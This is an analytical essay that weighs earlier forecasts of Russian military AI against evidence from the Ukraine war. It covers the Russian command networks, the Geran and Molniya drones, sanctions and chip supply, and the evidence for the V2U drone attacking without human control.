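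Edmonds told Eversden that the Pentagon should be most concerned about Russia's pursuit of AI and autonomy for information dominance, including its work on electronic warfare and space-based tools. He said American planners should "eschew the older mindset of the Russians just pounding you with artillery and tanks". He still expected the Russians to use both, but more efficiently and in a "much more integrated" way. In practice, this means drones and other sensors would quickly pass targets to the guns and missiles best placed to hit them.

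He also advised the Pentagon to "keep a close eye on" underwater systems that could attack American ships or submarines. This advice fits his 2017 article with Kofman on the strength of Russian undersea technology, which the report cites. The evidence for uncrewed systems was weaker. Galtel could survey the sea floor for up to 24 hours over 100 kilometres, but the report's profile of it mentions no weapons. The navy was also testing Surface, a field of mines that could purportedly recognise ships by their sound and magnetic field and decide which to attack. These systems were reasons to watch the area, as Edmonds recommended, but they did not show that Russia could already threaten the US Navy with autonomous weapons.

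Edmonds linked Russian expectations of fully autonomous weapons to a wider belief among Russian officials about the United States: "where we have an advantage, we're just going to keep pushing". He was describing their view, not endorsing it. If he was right, American promises to keep people in control would do little to slow Russian work on autonomy, because Russian planners would not believe them.

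Edmonds spoke to *National Defense* mainly about the economy. He said that the leading companies in Russian AI were state-sponsored and that the private sector lacked an environment that encouraged risk-taking and entrepreneurship. His point is consistent with the report and applies beyond basic research. Adapting foreign technology for military use also takes trial and error, so companies that avoid risk would hold back a country that follows others in AI as well as one that leads.

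## Where the assessments differ and what the war in Ukraine showed

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, nine months after the 2021 report came out. The war produced evidence that Edmonds and his co-authors had lacked. Ukrainian specialists could take apart captured Russian drones, and outside analysts could compare official claims with footage from the front. But most of this evidence concerns drones, and much of it comes from one of the two sides. Software is also hard to assess from outside, even in a captured weapon.

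### How serious the threat was

In 2021, Pentagon officials and the press described Russian military AI in more alarming terms than the report did. Groen spoke of more than 150 "AI-enabled" systems, and Newsweek ran a headline about an army of robot weapons, while the report gave a mixed assessment of Russia's prospects. Groen's office was promoting AI within the Defense Department, and a formidable rival strengthened its case. This is a reason to prefer the report's text to his summary of it, though he may still be right.

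Hildebrandt (2021), a security researcher in Germany, reviewed the report for the journal SIRIUS. His review is mostly descriptive and gives no separate estimate of the threat. He noted that Russian leaders do not usually disclose how far their AI systems have progressed and that the authors had limited information, but he credited them with presenting many early AI-enabled systems. Like Groen, he took the report's broad list at face value. He wrote that networked AI was meant to replace people almost entirely at every level of command. In the report, some officers speculated about this only for the lower levels, and others objected. The list thus gave both the report's sponsor and an academic reader a firmer impression of Russian AI than the profiles of individual systems justify.

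In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), Bendett expected Russia to lag behind the United States and China in the near to medium term but remain a capable power. He also raised the possibility that Russia's weakness adds to the danger, because a government that thinks it is falling behind may take greater risks in deploying AI. If he is right, less advanced Russian technology would not necessarily mean a smaller threat. His suggestion is hard to test without knowing how Russian leaders weigh such risks.

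It is unclear how much of the threat applies to the United States. Edmonds pointed out in April 2022 that Russia had planned and trained for a war against the United States and NATO, and that it was hard to say how its forces would have performed in one. Those forces have changed a great deal since then, but they have not fought an opponent with NATO's air power.

### The command network

In 2021, Edmonds predicted that Russia would use its artillery and tanks in a "much more integrated" way. He and Kofman were similarly confident about Russian forces in *Russia's Shock and Awe*, published in Foreign Affairs on 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion. They thought Putin might still hold back, but expected that if he attacked, he would use most of Russia's military, including its air force and navy, to overrun large parts of Ukraine, seize the capital and install a friendly government.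 They were right about the aim and scale of the invasion, but by late April Russian forces had failed to take Kyiv and had pulled back to concentrate on the east.

That month Edmonds tried to explain the failure in War on the Rocks. He separated the political circumstances of the invasion from weaknesses inherent in the Russian military, and dealt almost entirely with the politics. In his account, Putin and his defence minister, Shoigu, expected Ukraine to collapse quickly, so they saw no need to prepare the country for a long war and kept the plan secret even from the units that had to carry it out. Military staffs had little time to prepare, and interviews with captured soldiers suggested that many had not known the scope of the operation. Edmonds contrasted this with his own experience in Iraq and Afghanistan, where everyone at least knew they were going into combat.

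The explanation fits the opening weeks well. It is also convenient for analysts who had rated the Russian military highly, since it puts much of the blame on the Kremlin. Edmonds seems to have been aware of this. He admitted that many analysts of the Russian military, himself included, had been shocked, and wrote that political assumptions did not account for nearly all of the failures. He listed a "clear lack of effective command and control" among the weaknesses that appeared inherent. He planned a second article on these weaknesses, which would have been directly relevant to his 2021 prediction, but it does not seem to have appeared. The first article does not mention AI or drones.

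Later evidence suggests that the command problem was partly technical and older than Putin's misjudgement of Ukraine. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examines Russia's main digital command system for front-line units, which had reportedly gone into production by 2018. Reports from the field described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and little resistance to electronic warfare. The system is probably the programme that Edmonds and Bendett had presented in 2019 as Sozvezdie.

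CSIS concluded that Russia no longer prioritizes building a single, comprehensive automated control system. Bondar blamed institutions more than technology. The state institutes responsible for the system are good at missiles and electronic warfare equipment but poorly suited to modern software, and they still gather users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires. The ministry set common standards and adopted a Russian operating system, but front-line units relied on whatever worked, including AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and Discord, a chat service for gamers. The Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, and in early 2025 a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware spread among the troops.

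The software that volunteers and civilian engineers built in response does much of what Edmonds had expected. With Glaz/Groza, a pair of linked programs by an unknown developer, a drone operator marks a target and its location appears on the artillery's digital map. The software calculates how to aim, and the operator reports where the first round lands so the crew can correct its fire. According to CSIS, this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Pilot versions reached units in early 2024, and use was fairly widespread by August 2025. Edmonds was right about the direction of change, but the integration came later than his comments implied. It happened among small units and came largely from outside the ministry programmes that he and his co-authors had described.

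The ministry is still pursuing a larger system. In August 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced Svod, another tactical system, meant for all operational units. CSIS could not tell whether it is new or a reworked version of an earlier project. Russian military scholars wrote in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in managing drones. Because Russian officials tend to overstate progress, this admission is the most credible evidence of how far Russia still had to go. It deserves more weight than the ministry's video of Belousov inspecting a command post, which Bondar thought was probably propaganda.

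### Sanctions and the state-led model

In September 2022, CNA's Russia Studies Program published *A Year's Reflection*, a short paper looking back at the 2021 report. It collects the views of analysts who had worked on the report, but none of them signed the paper. Edmonds may have contributed, but the judgements are the programme's, not his. It is hard to find any article or interview since 2022 in which he discusses Russian AI or drones, though he may have done so in less prominent places or in government.

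The CNA analysts had not identified any use of AI by Russian forces in Ukraine, but they acknowledged that AI is difficult to detect because it lacks the usual visual signs. Footage of a strike can look much the same whether a person or a program steered the drone in its last seconds. The finding therefore shows that AI was not conspicuous in the first six months of the war, but Russia may still have been using it. The analysts chose not to write a sourced document, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly they had searched.

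The analysts called the outlook for AI and autonomy in Russia "bleak". Sanctions had cut off Western hardware and software and ended most foreign partnerships. IT specialists were leaving in greater numbers despite tax exemptions and cheap mortgages. The military was losing many of its reconnaissance drones and lacked long-range combat drones. It also appeared to be turning to Iran for drones, which the analysts read as a sign of fundamental problems that would probably persist.

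The forecast was most clearly wrong about the Iranian drones. CNA's analysts had taken Russia's purchase of them for a symptom of lasting weakness, but it became the basis of one of Russia's most successful weapons programmes. According to *From Shahed to Geran* (CSIS, 2026), Russia received its first shipment of Shahed attack drones in mid-August 2022. Ukrainian forces recovered the first publicly documented wreck from Russian use on 13 September, two days before CNA released its review. Russia then built the drone under licence as the Geran. Parallel factories ran competing design programmes, used ordinary electronics from Chinese markets and changed the design within weeks as Ukrainian defences adapted. Bondar and her co-author, Nicole Errera, stressed that the Geran stands out for the speed of these changes and not for technical sophistication.

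They were more perceptive about the volunteers who were delivering commercial drones to the troops and training operators, and expected this work to have a lasting effect on the Russian military. The Molniya attack drone is a good example of what followed. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, another 2026 study by Bondar, describes how volunteers first built it in garages. The government financed mass production once the drone had proved itself. The early model reportedly cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Every mass-produced version has basic software that keeps the drone on a target its operator has chosen if jamming breaks the link.

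Kronshtadt, the company behind the Orion strike drone, relied on government contracts and did much worse. In 2021 it presented a combat drone that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. CSIS found no evidence that Russia had fielded such swarms, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. This bears out the 2021 report's doubts about Russian mass production. The report had also expressed uncertainty about whether private developers would join military work. Many did after the invasion, and the state was better at expanding production of their successful designs than at producing its own.

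The government is now trying to apply the same approach to whole units. In August 2024 the ministry created Rubicon, a combat drone unit and training centre, partly from existing volunteer formations. *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* (Dowling, 2026) describes the attempt to expand elite drone units under a centralised command and the limits of that attempt. If central control comes between drone crews and the engineers who supply them, Russia could lose some of the speed that made the volunteers useful.

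Russia still depends on imported chips, and sanctions have not stopped it from obtaining them. CSIS used a Ukrainian military intelligence database to identify 705 AI-capable components in recovered Russian drones. US companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the components overall, but China was the main route for foreign chips into Russia. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, so it is better evidence of where Russian electronics come from than of how many drones use AI.

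Russian developers have also adapted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, including Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. This is what one would expect from the 2021 report's argument about following the leaders. There is less evidence of military use. In her study of command systems, Bondar relied partly on civilian job advertisements to identify the models Russian developers use, and Russian assessments placed the military's language technology at an early research stage. Russian specialists rated image recognition much more highly. In *Russia's domestic drone push is a mixed bag*, Sherman (2026) drew a similar contrast from more than a decade of Russian technology policy, arguing that the country can excel at software but often fails at hardware.

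CNA's gloomy forecast still looks reasonable for Russian AI as a whole, since CSIS also found that Russia is not competing with the major powers at the frontier. But the forecast was too pessimistic about what an army could do with cheap drones, foreign chips and other countries' models. It is harder to say how much AI has contributed, because the Geran and the Molniya are cheap and numerous enough to be useful without it.

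Russia's progress has not given it a secure lead over Ukraine. Kofman argued in early 2026 that, despite talk of a drone revolution, both sides still faced ordinary wartime problems such as manpower, munitions and command. According to the summary in Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, Feb. 9–17, 2026*, he thought time was gradually turning against Russia, whose permanent losses had begun to exceed its monthly recruitment. He also wanted Western states to help Ukraine regain superiority in drones, which implies that Ukraine had lost it. By June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credited new Ukrainian systems, including more autonomous ones, with reversing recent Russian gains. Because the advantage can shift within months, assessments of Russian drones quickly become outdated.

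### Where human control ends

In 2021, Edmonds and his co-authors could not establish where Russian officers thought human control should end. The ministry adopted a concept for weapons that use AI in July 2022, and it became public at the United Nations in March 2023. In his CNAS report, Bendett found that Russian military thinkers expected machines to replace people eventually but still thought people had to remain firmly in the loop in the near term. According to CSIS, Russian doctrine likewise leaves decisions to commanders and uses AI to support them.

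CSIS judged in 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", an attack drone called the V2U, and was still developing it despite civilian casualties.

The best evidence for this judgement is that recent V2Us have no communications link. Those that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, so an operator could have controlled them at least some of the time. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have steered them or approved an attack after launch. They also had enough computing power to run software that recognises objects in camera images. If they chose targets in flight, they did so without human input.

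How the drones behave in flight is less certain. CSIS reported that in May 2025 seven V2Us left a planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. This would be a disturbing example of machines choosing targets, but it happened before the modems disappeared from recovered drones, so an operator may have been involved. The idea that V2Us coordinate by recognising one another visually is an inference, as Bondar acknowledged. The absence of modems also does not show how reliably the software tells a military vehicle from a civilian one. The evidence fits the word "likely" in Bondar's summary better than it fits her case study, which treats full autonomy as established.

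Most of the technical findings come from Ukrainian specialists and intelligence officers, who can examine the wreckage but also have an interest in publicising reckless Russian behaviour. But they do not always play up Russian AI. Reports credited the Lancet with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that AI might have guided its final approach. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked more like that of a human-controlled drone. Their doubts about the Lancet's autonomy make their findings on the V2U somewhat more credible.

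In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, Dubow (2026) wrote that a drone with no connection to its original operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The drone killed three civilians. If the earlier accounts of the V2U are correct, this was probably not the first attack of its kind. To establish which attack was the first, investigators would have to show that the software selected the people or vehicles it hit, rather than continuing toward a target an operator had already picked.

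That difference also separates the V2U from most Russian drones. A person selects the Molniya's target before the software takes over, so the Pentagon would class it as semi-autonomous. A V2U that finds its own target would count as an autonomous weapon. Both could fit Colonel-General Zarudnitsky's 2021 formula of "setting tasks for the robot", if sending a drone to search an area counts as a task. Russian officials can therefore keep endorsing human control while their forces use weapons that attack without anyone's approval. A draft Russian AI law from March 2026 would not resolve this, because it exempts defence and security.

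Jamming probably explains the change better than doctrine does, since a drone that needs no radio link gives electronic warfare units no signal to block. Ukraine has the same incentive to use such drones. Both countries now use AI-powered drones, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.
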